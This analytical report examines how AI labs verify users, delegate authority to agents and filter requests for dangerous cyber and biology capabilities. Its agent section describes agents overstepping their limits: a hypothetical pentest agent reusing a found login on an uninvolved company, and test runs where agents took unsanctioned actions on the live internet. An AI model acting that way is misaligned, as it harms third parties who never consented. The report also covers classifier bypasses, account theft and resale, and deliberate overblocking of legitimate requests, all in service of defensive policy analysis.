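A member who loses every sign-in method can enter a recovery key, which works only once, and then has to wait 48 hours. The delay gives the real owner time to react if a thief has entered the key. OpenAI's support staff cannot reset the password or add a new sign-in method, so a member who has also lost the recovery keys may lose the account permanently.

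### The route for organisations

Any employee can start an organisation's application for Daybreak Blue, but an administrator must approve and submit it. For Daybreak Red, an owner of the company's workspace or API account contacts OpenAI's account representative. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, Persona may then ask the company to complete a "Know Your Business" check, the corporate version of KYC, and OpenAI then assesses whether the company is eligible and suitable.

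OpenAI might not check each employee's ID. It relies on the customer company to know its staff and control how they sign in. Companies with Red access must enforce single sign-on, which sends employees through the company's own login system. When someone leaves and the company closes their login, they also lose access to Daybreak. In April, OpenAI said that instead of enrolling their users in Advanced Account Security, organisations could attest that this login resists phishing.

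Somewhat oddly, OpenAI checks the model of a freelancer's security key before it relaxes any safeguards, yet for the more dangerous tier it can accept an employer's word about how staff sign in. The employer knows things that OpenAI cannot, because it has interviewed its staff and can see whether they turn up for work. It can also dismiss them. That is a reasonable basis for trusting a bank with a large security department, but a weaker one for trusting a four-person consultancy, where the person who attests to the login system may also be its main user.

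Software that calls the API usually sends an API key, a long string of characters that works for anyone who copies it. A physical security key does not help here because nobody is present to touch it. But companies enable Daybreak separately for each project, so an API key leaked from the payments firm's chatbot would not give access to the security team's project. Only an owner of the whole API account can change these settings, and even an owner cannot enable Daybreak for the default project.

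For API access to GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI by default also requires an allowlist of the network addresses from which it will accept requests. If an intruder copies the API key, it won't work from an address that isn't on the list. The allowlist cannot stop a dishonest employee or an intruder already inside the customer's network.

### Nationality, location and permission to test

A passport shows its holder's citizenship, but a driving licence usually does not. A laboratory that accepts either document may know who a user is without knowing their nationality.

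Location is also hard to establish. Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* describes the checks Anthropic uses to exclude users in mainland China, including phone numbers, foreign payment cards and matching billing addresses. In April 2026 Anthropic began asking selected users for a photo ID and a live selfie. Since September 2025 it has also barred any entity more than half owned by companies based in unsupported regions, wherever that entity operates.

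Some large companies reportedly got round these rules. The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026) relays a Financial Times report, based on unnamed sources, that Ant Financial and other Chinese companies had unauthorised access to Anthropic's coding agent. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*, the alleged methods included overseas subsidiaries, cloud services and VPNs, which make a connection appear to come from another country. Checking the account holder would not necessarily reveal this, because the subsidiary may be a real company with a real foreign address.

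Nationality checks have the same weakness when many people share an account. After the US order of June 2026, which concerned foreign nationals, Anthropic cut off all customers instead of separating them by nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned affected businesses in its guide *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that they might also have to control foreign employees' indirect use of a model through internal tools.

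Of the five facts, permission to test a system has the weakest check, although it distinguishes the developer from the intruder. OpenAI limits Daybreak to systems the user owns, operates or has explicit authority to test, and requires approved users to agree to its policy on cyber abuse. During its review, OpenAI may ask about an organisation's security capabilities and planned work. The answers help it judge the applicant, but they do not show who owns a particular program.

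For some targets, a laboratory could also check that the user controls the target. It could ask someone who wants to test a website to publish a code there first, as issuers of website security certificates often do, because only a person who controls the site can comply. Ownership of source code is harder to check because an intruder's copy of a program is identical to the developer's. The laboratory could ask for a signed letter from the owner, but would then have to verify the owner as well.

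### What verification does to the odds

Even without knowing who owns the code, a laboratory can use a verified identity to decide how to treat an ambiguous request. Bayes' rule gives the calculation:

posterior odds of misuse = prior odds of misuse × likelihood ratio of the request

The prior odds are the odds, before the laboratory looks at the request, that the user means harm. The likelihood ratio is the probability that a malicious user would send such a request, divided by the probability that an honest user would. The numbers in this example are invented.

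Suppose the odds that an ordinary account is malicious are 1 to 1,000. On a given day, 20% of malicious users and 1% of honest ones ask a model to find flaws in a login program. The likelihood ratio is therefore 20, and the odds that an account making this request is malicious are 1 to 50. If helping one intruder does as much harm as helping 200 developers does good, the laboratory should answer only when the odds of misuse are below 1 to 200, so it refuses.

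Now suppose identity checks deter or reject most people who mean harm, so that only one approved user in 50,000 does. If the same request comes from an approved account, the posterior odds that the user means harm are 1 to 2,500, so the laboratory should answer.

This calculation assumes that approved users control their own accounts. If thieves control one approved account in 1,000, the prior odds return to roughly those of an ordinary account. The table also shows what happens if hardware keys reduce theft to one account in 100,000.

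| Account (invented figures) | Prior odds of misuse | Posterior odds | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 to 1,000 | 1 to 50 | Refuse |
| Approved, none stolen | 1 to 50,000 | 1 to 2,500 | Answer |
| Approved, 1 in 1,000 stolen | about 1 to 980 | about 1 to 49 | Refuse |
| Approved, 1 in 100,000 stolen | about 1 to 33,000 | about 1 to 1,700 | Answer |

A laboratory that overlooked the thefts would still calculate odds of 1 to 2,500 and answer. A stricter ID check would not solve the problem, because even if no approved user meant any harm, the theft of one account in 1,000 would leave the posterior odds at about 1 to 50. This is the best argument for requiring a hardware key as well as a passport.

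The single likelihood ratio is a simplification. Honest security staff ask about flaws more often than other users, which lowers the ratio for approved accounts. But someone who steals a security researcher's account probably does it to ask such questions, which raises the ratio. A laboratory could replace the invented figures with its own by comparing confirmed misuse on approved and ordinary accounts and counting how many approved accounts turn out to be stolen.

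### Stolen sessions and keys

A hardware key protects the sign-in. The browser then stores a session token, which keeps the user signed in, and malicious software on the computer can copy it. Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, explains that an attacker who replays a stolen token skips the login page and any second factor. The shorter sessions in Advanced Account Security give an attacker less time to use the token, but that may still be enough.

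Kirk's team at Okta, which sells sign-in security, examined stolen data released on Telegram in August 2026. The data came from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries and contained thousands of unexpired session tokens for major technology and AI providers, along with dozens of valid API keys. Okta has a commercial interest in making this threat look serious, but its finding is based on working credentials in the data, not on an estimate.

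Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, has handled cases in which attackers connected stolen credentials to a resale service within minutes. The victims' charges reached nearly a million dollars before anyone contained the theft. Attackers also buy or steal developer accounts with administrative powers and use them to create new API keys, remove spending limits and disable alerts and logging. In an organisation with Daybreak, the owner of the API account can also turn the tier on for another project. The owner's login therefore needs at least as much protection as the logins of people who use the models.

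These thieves wanted cheap computing, and the cases involve ordinary paid access. Approved accounts give thieves a further incentive because their safeguards are weaker.

### Resold access

Some account holders sell their access willingly. Qian describes middlemen in China, known as transfer stations, who forward customers' requests to Claude through accounts that appear legitimate. They can charge as little as a tenth of the official price, partly because they resell other people's unused quota and exploit corporate and educational discounts. The trade is fairly open. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Dagher, Xiao and Feldman, 2026) found about six tenants of one Beijing office building who spend their days selling access to American models.

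The laboratory sees the account and the middleman's network address, but not the person who wrote the request. Better ID checks make such accounts more expensive, but they also create a market for people willing to pass the checks. Qian reports, partly from informal conversations, that agents recruit people in lower-income countries to do this. Those people may face legal consequences for what someone else did in their name, and sellers can reuse their biometric data to open fraudulent bank accounts.

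A hardware key cannot prevent the resale of access if its owner is taking part, because the owner can sign in and pass along other people's requests. But it makes fraud harder to run in bulk. Okta had not seen passkeys in any of the fake sign-up campaigns it tracked. Anthropic reported in February that one network of resellers had managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts.

Qian argues that suspending accounts achieves little because suppliers can replace them within hours. This is persuasive for accounts that need only an email address and a phone number, but less so for Daybreak Red, where a reseller who loses an account has to find another company that can pass OpenAI's review.

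### The Mythos Preview breach

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of users in a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview in April, on the day Anthropic announced it. Anthropic had reserved the model for members of Project Glasswing. Bloomberg cited documents and a person familiar with the matter. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*, adds that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used that person's access and leaked information about Anthropic's past practices to guess the model's location. It reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment.

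If this account is right, a more thorough identity check would not have helped, because the contractor already had legitimate access to part of the system. Anthropic needed the model's servers to reject any user without permission to use the model, even one who had found the right address. Besides vetting its customers, a laboratory has to restrict its contractors to the systems they need.

David Lindner, a security executive, told Fortune that a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the 40 or so approved companies probably had access. He is right that a leak becomes more likely as more people have access, although the forum group reportedly got in through a contractor. Lindner also concluded that China must already have breached the model, but the group's success is very weak evidence of that.

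### Errors, exclusion and privacy

OpenAI has also removed access from people it had already approved. After correcting a technical problem in its verification process, it took Daybreak Blue away from the affected individual accounts and told users, "This was our error." It emailed them instructions for verifying again, but judged the new applications by its current requirements and did not promise to restore access. A researcher could therefore lose the tool in the middle of an investigation and then fail the second review because the rules had become stricter.

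Applicants who fail verification can try again only if the system offers another attempt. If it does not, support staff cannot override the decision or explain which checks led to it. Preventing overrides makes sense for security, because an attacker who cannot fool the ID check may try to persuade a support worker to help. But an honest applicant whose name has changed since their passport was issued may have nobody to ask for help.

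NIST's guidelines require identity-proofing services to handle complaints and correct problems. They also describe trained referees who can help applicants who lack the usual documents. OpenAI could set up a small appeals team, separate from ordinary support, and require two reviewers to agree to any reversal. That would give honest applicants a remedy without letting any one employee approve an account.

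Some people cannot qualify at all because Daybreak is not available in every region. *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models behind a physical security*, from the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind the hardware-key standard, says OpenAI is also tightening restrictions on high-risk entities and jurisdictions. A regional ban blocks a hospital's security team along with criminals in the same city, but the criminals are more likely to buy access from a reseller.

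Applicants who do qualify give up some privacy, because the check links their legal identity to an account that may hold details of a client's unrepaired systems. The check also excludes researchers who work under a pseudonym for their own safety. Identity data can also leak. Okta found names, phone numbers or email addresses in plain text in nearly 18% of one common type of stolen login token. A laboratory can reduce these risks by keeping a record that the check succeeded, deleting the document images, and hiding users' names from staff who review prompts.

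A verified identity makes it harder for a banned user to come back and gives investigators a starting point, but it does not prove who committed an attack. As Kirk points out, criminals who use stolen accounts are harder to trace, and the laboratory's records will lead investigators to the victim first. A laboratory should therefore contact the account holder before treating them as the culprit.

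These drawbacks are easier to justify for capabilities such as exploit writing, which can seriously harm people who never agreed to the risk, than for everyday chatbot use. OpenAI largely makes this distinction with Daybreak. Individuals who do not qualify for it can still use ChatGPT with its standard safeguards.

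## Whose authority an AI agent acts under

A laboratory that verifies an account holder learns who agreed to its rules. An agent can then work under that account for hours, call other companies' services and start other agents to do parts of the job. Those services receive no information about the ID check. They receive a credential, such as a password, an API key or an access token (a string that a program presents in place of a password), and usually accept anyone who presents a valid one.

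Many people give the agent their own login, which NIST's *Back to the Future* criticises because it destroys accountability. *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (Darinor, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a web page containing hidden instructions and exports a company's customer list. The customer database logs an ordinary export by an employee at two in the morning, and nothing in the log shows that a machine did it. Enterprise Security Tech reports that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and its partners recommend giving every agent a distinct identity with narrow permissions.

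### From the person to the agent

Suppose the payments firm hires a security firm to test its server, and one of the security firm's testers gives the job to an agent. The tester is the person who sets the task. The security firm is the organisation, which employs the tester, holds Daybreak Red approval and has a contract with the payments firm. The application, such as Codex, is the software that connects the model to its tools. The agent is one run of that application, with its own instructions and history. Each helper agent it starts extends the chain. The payments firm, which is outside this chain, gives the permission to attack the server.

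*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each instance, meaning a single run of an AI system, its own ID. Two instances of the same model can behave differently because they have different instructions or because an attacker has hijacked one of them. The ID would combine a unique identifier with information such as the system's documentation, past incidents, and links to the instances that started this instance or that it started. If police traced a scam call to a helper agent, they could follow the links back to the agent and user behind the campaign. But a user could break a link by copying the text of one session into a new one.

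An agent's ID need not name anyone. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) use the term "identity binding" for the separate process of verifying a person or company and linking them to an agent, as a number plate links a car to its registered owner. They also propose certificates that confirm particular facts about an agent, such as which tools it can use.

Flanagan (2026) points out in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that knowing which software sent a request reveals very little about whether to allow it. For a request to be allowed, the agent needs evidence that someone gave it permission.

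### A credential for one task

Under delegated authority, a person lets an agent use some of their permissions without giving it their login. Many websites already support a similar arrangement through OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a user give an app access to their calendar, for example, without revealing their password. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes adapting OAuth 2.0 for agents. The user signs in to an identity provider, registers the agent there and issues it a delegation token. A service can then check the user's token and the agent's token with the same provider.

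An OAuth extension called token exchange, published in January 2020, can put both names in one token. At the security firm, the tester would first sign in and receive a token that identifies her. The agent would use its own cryptographic key to prove that it is a program the firm has registered. The application would send both proofs to the firm's authorisation server and ask for permission to test the payments firm's machine. If the firm's policy allows this, the server would sign a new token like this one:

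| Part of the token | Example | What the receiving service checks |
|---|---|---|
| Person | The tester | Whether she may order this test |
| Agent | Run 4471 of the firm's testing agent | Whether it accepts this agent |
| Destination | The payments firm's test gateway | Whether the token is for this service |
| Permitted actions | Scan and attempt logins, but change nothing | Whether the request is on the list |
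| Expiry | 15 minutes after issue | Whether the time has run out |

The agent presents the token with each request. The gateway, a machine the payments firm set up to receive test traffic, checks the signature and contents before it passes the request on, and logs both names. The application can renew the token until the contract ends.

Helper agents need tokens too. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of a widely used sign-in standard, would require services to check the whole chain and would forbid anyone to pass on more permission than they hold. If *P* is a set of permitted actions, then

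*P*(helper) ⊆ *P*(agent) ⊆ *P*(tester)

where ⊆ means "is contained in". This rule stops permissions from growing along the chain, but it does not make the first grant a sensible one. If the tester can reach the systems of twelve clients and gives the agent all her permissions, the agent can pass access to all twelve on to a helper without breaking the rule.

The tester or her employer can revoke the permission through the authorisation server. A service that checks with that server on every request will reject the agent immediately. A service that checks only the token's signature and expiry time will keep accepting it until it expires, which takes up to 15 minutes here but could take eight hours with a longer-lived token. The server must also cancel the helpers' tokens, or the helpers will keep working after the main agent has stopped.

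Organisations can already do much of this. NIST says that existing standards support short-lived, narrow tokens, and that one of them, DPoP, makes a stolen token useless without the agent's private key. NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting tokens in September. The Model Context Protocol, which many agents use to connect to tools, relies on OAuth. Yet Darinor reports that most agent software still acts under the user's own token.

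Longer chains of delegation are harder to handle. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that OAuth assumes a person is present to give consent and delegates only once, to a single program. The token exchange standard lets a token list earlier agents in a chain but forbids services from basing access decisions on them. Engineers are still developing standards to fill this gap. One of these, Transaction Tokens, would carry the original permission from service to service and narrow it along the way. The FIDO Alliance's work on sign-in methods for agents is at an early stage. The instance IDs, South and colleagues' delegation tokens and OIDC-A are all proposals.

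In February, NIST asked the industry how an agent should prove its authority and how to tie its actions to a person's approval (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*). It received more than 600 responses. The summary of a November talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), still describes the resulting demonstration project as planned. The project will begin with agents inside a single enterprise, where the owner has more control, and leave agents from untrusted outside sources for later.

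### A test that reaches another company

On the third day of the test, the agent breaks into the payments firm's server, as it should. It finds a file there containing a login for another server, which belongs to the accounting company that handles the payments firm's invoices. The tester has asked the agent to find out how far an intruder could get, so it tries the login from the payments firm's server. The login works, giving the agent access to the accounting company's server even though that company never agreed to the test.

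The agent's limited token did not prevent this, because the accounting company's server does not check such tokens. It accepts a password, and the agent had found one. *Back to the Future* warns that even an agent with strictly limited authorisation may look for forgotten credentials and use them to gain more access.

Agents have overstepped in a similar way in tests. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, describes a cybersecurity challenge that the UK AI Security Institute ran 122 times with several models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, including an attempt to add malicious code to a public software project. Their sandbox gave them more access than the institute meant them to use, so they could exceed their authority without defeating any technical barrier. One challenge cannot show how often this happens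 in paid security tests.

The laboratory can see what the application sends to the model, which probably includes the file and the command that used the login. It does not have the contract, and the second server could easily belong to the payments firm too. If the security firm includes a list of permitted systems in the task, the model or a classifier can compare each address with that list. The laboratory can also block the next request or suspend the account, but it can't stop a program the agent has already started on somebody else's server.

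**The security firm** has the contract and the agent's full record, and can shut down the agent and its programs. A sandbox that lets the agent connect only to the payments firm would not block the connection to the accounting company, which starts from the payments firm's server. The security firm needs software that checks each command before it runs and holds any that contains an unlisted address, so that the tester can decide about those few. If she had to approve every command, she would probably start clicking "allow" without reading, a habit NIST calls consent fatigue.

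**The accounting company** sees a valid login from a customer's network address. It can end the session, change the password and limit what that login can reach, but it cannot revoke the agent's permission to run the test because it never gave that permission. It cannot identify the security firm, the tester or the laboratory from its logs, so it has to start by calling the payments firm. An ID sent with the login would shorten the search. But a real intruder would leave the ID out, so the company would still need its ordinary defences.

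The simplest way to prevent the problem was for the payments firm to block outgoing connections from its server during the test. Otherwise the responsibility falls mainly on the security firm, which knew the limits of the contract and chose the agent's tools. The laboratory is a useful additional safeguard, and a better one if the security firm tells it those limits.

### Products built on a model

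The security firm's own tester gave the agent its task. Many agents instead work for customers of a developer that has built a product on a laboratory's model. The laboratory then sees the developer's API key, which may cover requests from thousands of people. *IDs for AI Systems* notes that a laboratory would have to work with the developer to get an ID to the end user, and leaves longer chains of companies to future research.

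This makes it hard for the laboratory to respond to misuse in proportion. If one customer in 10,000 misuses the product, the laboratory can cut off the developer, which punishes the other 9,999, or ask the developer to find the culprit. If the developer labelled each request with a stable pseudonym for the customer who sent it, the laboratory could link one customer's requests and block only that pseudonym, without learning the customer's name. But a dishonest developer could invent new pseudonyms whenever the laboratory blocked one, so the scheme works only if the laboratory has also vetted the developer.

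OpenAI avoids this problem by barring customers from using Daybreak in customer-facing products, reselling access or passing outsiders' requests through an approved account. The security firm may still test the payments firm's server, because it has the owner's permission, but its clients cannot prompt the model themselves. As long as customers obey these rules, everyone who uses the reduced safeguards has OpenAI's approval, either as an individual or through an organisation. OpenAI refers companies that want to serve outsiders to a separate Daybreak Partner Program.

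For products built on its restricted models, Anthropic gives up knowing who the end user is and relies on its output-only rule to limit what that user can do. This lets a small company benefit from a strong model without passing the checks itself, which Daybreak's internal-use rule does not allow. But a customer who cannot type a prompt may still supply the code that the model reads, and could hide instructions in it. The developer therefore has to treat everything a customer uploads as a possible attempt to steer the agent.

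### Tracing agents without tracking people

Identifiers that help investigators can also reveal private information about honest users. Flanagan gives the example of someone who asks an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition, stays within a budget and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. Airlines' websites can already record a visit, but an agent's request may also contain the reason for the trip. If the agent uses the same identifier everywhere, the companies it deals with can combine their records, as advertisers do with cookies.

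*IDs for AI Systems* acknowledges this danger and adds others. Hackers could steal the database that links agents to accounts, or a government could demand it. Companies could also use the records to rank people and refuse service to those with low scores.

One remedy is to prove permission without revealing identity. The payments firm's gateway must verify that the security firm authorised this agent for this test, but it doesn't need the tester's name. Chan and colleagues suggest selective disclosure, which shows each party only the information it needs. They also suggest a trusted intermediary that would hold the legal identity and release it only to authorised parties, for example for legal action.

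An agent could also use a different identifier with each service or for each task. This would make it harder for companies to match their records, but also harder for them to recognise an agent that had caused trouble elsewhere. The issuer could keep a private list of which identifiers belong together and consult it after a complaint. That would preserve most of the benefit for investigators, but the list would be a tempting target, so the issuer should delete entries after a fixed period.

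The case for traceable agents is strongest where an agent can do serious harm to outsiders, as in security testing. Chan and colleagues recommended only limited experiments, mainly in settings such as financial transactions and contact with people. They thought services should continue to admit agents without IDs. A person whose agent compares flight prices should not have to leave a permanent record with every airline.

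## Checking requests while the model is running

A laboratory can't predict the next request even if it knows who holds an account and whose instructions an agent is following, so it checks each request while the user waits. Anthropic relies on this check especially heavily for Claude Fable 5. It announced at launch that the check covered three areas (cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation). The check also covered the development of frontier AI models in a way that users could not see, but Anthropic ended this secrecy within days.

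### How the classifiers work

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes a two-stage cybersecurity check. The first stage is a probe, a small program that reads the model's activations (the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text). The probe screens all traffic, and it adds little computation because the model has to compute those numbers anyway. When the probe flags a conversation as suspicious, a second classifier, itself a language model, reads the conversation. The combined results of the two stages determine whether the service blocks it.

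For illustration, suppose the probe flags one conversation in 20. The second classifier, which takes more compute, then runs on only 5% of the traffic, but it can't catch anything the probe missed. If the probe catches 99% of harmful conversations and the second classifier catches 95% of those, together they catch about 94%. It therefore makes sense to set the probe's threshold low, so that it misses few harmful conversations, and let the second classifier clear most of what the probe flags.

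To train its cybersecurity classifiers, Anthropic collected examples of forbidden exchanges and altered them to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most. It then kept adding attacks from its automated red teams. It gave extra weight to long agentic tasks because they would allow abuse on a large scale. For biology, Anthropic writes a list of rules, which it calls a constitution, that separates blocked from allowed content, and bases the training examples on it.

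Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the classifiers check the model's output as well as the user's request. An innocent-looking question can therefore trigger a block if the answer is dangerous.

An agent may work for many turns before safeguards block it. Anthropic ran Fable 5's safeguards on ExploitBench, a test in which a model tries to build exploits for known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. The delay may not help an attacker much, since Anthropic also reports that Fable 5 made no progress on its cybersecurity tests when the classifiers were blocking. But an honest user whose agent triggers the same classifier could have a task cut off when it is well under way.

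### What happens after a flag

Most requests pass the check. When one does not, the service can refuse it, slow the user down or hand the request to a weaker model. Refusing is the simplest option, but it gives an honest user nothing. To slow a user down, the service could cap the number of requests an account can send after several flags. The cap would not withhold any particular answer, but trying new wordings until one gets through would take longer. Handing the request to a weaker model at least gives an honest user some help.

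Fable's response depends on how the customer reaches it. Anthropic's own apps switched to Claude Opus 4.8 automatically. The API, by default, blocks the request and returns the category of reason. Developers can write code to try another model, or opt in to automatic fallback, in which case the API response records the fallback. An agent that the payments firm built on the API would therefore stop unless someone had planned for a refusal.

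Fallback protects people only if the second model is much worse at the dangerous task. In a test of writing exploits for the Firefox browser, with safeguards off, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. Opus 4.8 also has cybersecurity safeguards of its own, so a request that falls back may still get no answer. By September Anthropic had a newer model, Opus 5, which wrote working exploits in 52.4% of attempts, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Fable 5.1 sends flagged biology requests to Opus 5 but still sends cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, and these scores are a likely reason. A laboratory that relies on fallback may have to keep an old model running for years because its newer ones are too good at hacking.

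### The safety margin

Anthropic sorts requests into four groups: clearly harmless, probably harmless, ambiguous and clearly harmful. Fable's classifiers are designed to block the ambiguous and clearly harmful ones. They also block many probably harmless ones, and Anthropic calls this deliberate overblocking the safety margin. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

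The margin partly compensates for the classifiers' mistakes. If a classifier rates a harmful request as slightly safer than it is, the request probably still falls within the margin and the service blocks it. The margin also makes weak jailbreaks less useful. Many unblock only one narrow behaviour, and with a wide margin that behaviour is often something harmless that Anthropic was blocking as a precaution.

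This protection also inconveniences honest users. After outside researchers reported a bypass in June, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported method in more than 99% of cases. But the new classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

### When blocking is worth the cost

How wide the margin should be depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability that a request is an attempt at misuse, *H* the harm that answering would do in that case, and *C* the cost of blocking a legitimate request. The laboratory should block when

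*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

The left side is the expected harm from answering, and the right side is the expected cost of blocking. In the earlier invented example, the odds that someone asking about a login program meant harm were 1 to 50 (about 2%) for an ordinary account and 1 to 2,500 (about 0.04%) for an approved one. Suppose that helping an intruder does $20,000 of harm, and that blocking an honest developer wastes $100 of her time.

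| User (invented figures) | Probability of misuse | Expected harm from answering | Expected cost of blocking | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2% | $400 | $98 | Block |
| Vetted | 0.04% | $8 | about $100 | Answer |

The two users sent the same words. With these costs, the laboratory should block any request with more than about a 0.5% chance of being malicious.

Switching to a weaker model instead of refusing changes both costs. Suppose the switch leaves an honest developer only $5 worse off, and the weaker model would give an intruder half as much help, so that switching prevents $10,000 of harm instead of $20,000. The threshold drops from 0.5% to about 0.05%, and the laboratory should switch models even when a request is 99.9% likely to be harmless. The ordinary user gets the weaker model, while the vetted user, at 0.04%, narrowly keeps the stronger one. A wide margin can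 be reasonable even if nearly everyone it affects is honest, provided the weaker model is a good substitute.

The disruption caused by blocking a request is hard to estimate because it depends on the user and the task. A user with a quick question may not notice being switched to a weaker model, but a biologist may need exactly the ability that the weaker model lacks. Stopping an agent halfway through changing a company's software can also do serious damage. *H*, the expected harm from answering, is even harder to estimate, particularly in biology, where the worst outcome is so bad that even a tiny probability of misuse can justify a block. *H* should include only the harm that the answer adds, because blocking a request prevents little if an intruder can get equally good help from a model that anyone can download.

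A laboratory may set the margin too wide when it chooses these numbers, because it would take much of the blame for a catastrophe, while its users suffer most of the harm from a needless block. Competition discourages this, since customers who are blocked too often can go elsewhere.

### How often honest users ran into the classifiers

Anthropic's launch figure for Fable 5 is that fewer than 5% of sessions involve a fallback. This is not a false-positive rate, because it counts flags on both harmful and harmless requests. It is also an average over very different users. If biologists accounted for 30 of every 1,000 sessions and Fable flagged all 30, the overall rate could still be below 5%, even though the model would be useless to them for their main work.

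The rate was higher on a set of demanding tasks. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models, recorded fallbacks by Fable 5 on roughly 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly on science questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Ordinary refusal tests can miss these fallbacks. In one of Anthropic's tests, Fable 5 refused only 0.01% of harmless prompts on sensitive subjects, but that test counts the prompts a model declines to engage with, so it leaves out those that Opus answers after a fallback.

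Complaints began at once, some from people who liked the model. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the release but called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Anthropic had expected complaints. Its head of product management, Dianne Penn, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch and that some legitimate scientific and security work could go to Opus, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*.

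The blogger thezvi defended the arrangement in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, arguing that Anthropic would not have released Fable without these filters, so users would have been using Opus all the time instead of 5% of the time. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks fallback made them worse off than before the launch. It is less reassuring to a company whose long-running agent, built on Fable, stops or changes models in the middle of a task.

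Fable 5 launched with almost all biology requests blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) explains that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. Precision is difficult because helpful and harmful research can involve the same steps. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and work on captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, began with isolating toxic parts of snake venom.

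Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier. In its tests, this cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Fable could now explain symptoms and laboratory results, teach biology and help with more clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, so the change mainly helped patients, students and clinicians.

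Anthropic repeated the 85% figure when it launched Fable 5.1, this time for harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Both figures compare the new classifier with the one Fable 5 had at launch, so the second is not a further cut.

**Coding.** With Fable 5.1, Anthropic measured 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks per session of Claude Code, its coding agent. Part of the drop came from the decision to allow searches for vulnerabilities, so the figure does not show how much more accurate the classifier became.

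A test in the Fable 5.1 system card comes closer to measuring accuracy. Anthropic sampled cybersecurity traffic from two older Opus models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5 did, but more than Opus 5. Anthropic attributes the gap with Opus 5 to a wider safety margin, which it chose because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking. The test still depends on an AI grader applying Anthropic's definition of defensive work, so a security team with a broader definition would count more false positives.

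Fable 5.1 still redirects requests for authorised break-in tests, exploit writing and searches for flaws in compiled programs, which are in the form a computer runs and don't include the source code a person wrote. Anthropic's reason for the last restriction is that attackers are more likely than defenders to lack the source code. That seems right on average, but a hospital checking a medical device usually doesn't have the manufacturer's source code either.

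Fable 5.2 kept strong safeguards in both fields, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but the 85% and 60% figures are for earlier versions.

### Whether Anthropic told users

In its launch announcement, Anthropic named three areas in which Fable 5 would fall back to Opus 4.8, and promised to tell users every time. The system card, published the same day, described different treatment for requests aimed at developing frontier AI models, such as building the systems that train them. Anthropic would make Fable's answers to these requests less effective, rather than switch to another model. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original wording, which said the safeguards would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic could change the prompt, alter the model's activations as it worked, or add a small set of specially trained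 weights. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

The statement was on page 13 of the document, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, and caused an immediate outcry. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, wrote one of the more careful criticisms in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. He found the visible filters sensitive and potentially frustrating, but thought Anthropic was within its rights to use them. He objected to Anthropic making a model less capable without telling him, and asked why it had not used a classifier and fallback for AI research too. Goldman reported that Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, thought the policy strengthened the argument that laboratories use safety as an excuse for monopoly.

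Anthropic reversed the policy on 10 June, one day after the launch, and apologised. In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), it said it had made the safeguard invisible to ship quickly. Users can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so Anthropic would have needed more time to make one robust. It said the invisible safeguard could also be narrower, with very few false positives.

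Visible safeguards do help people probe a classifier, since someone who learns each time that they have been caught can adjust the next attempt. But this applies equally to hacking and biological weapons, where Anthropic had accepted visible safeguards from the start. Secrecy also affected more than the 0.03%. Any researcher who got a poor answer about training a model would have had to wonder whether Fable had failed or Anthropic had weakened it, and could not have found out by asking.

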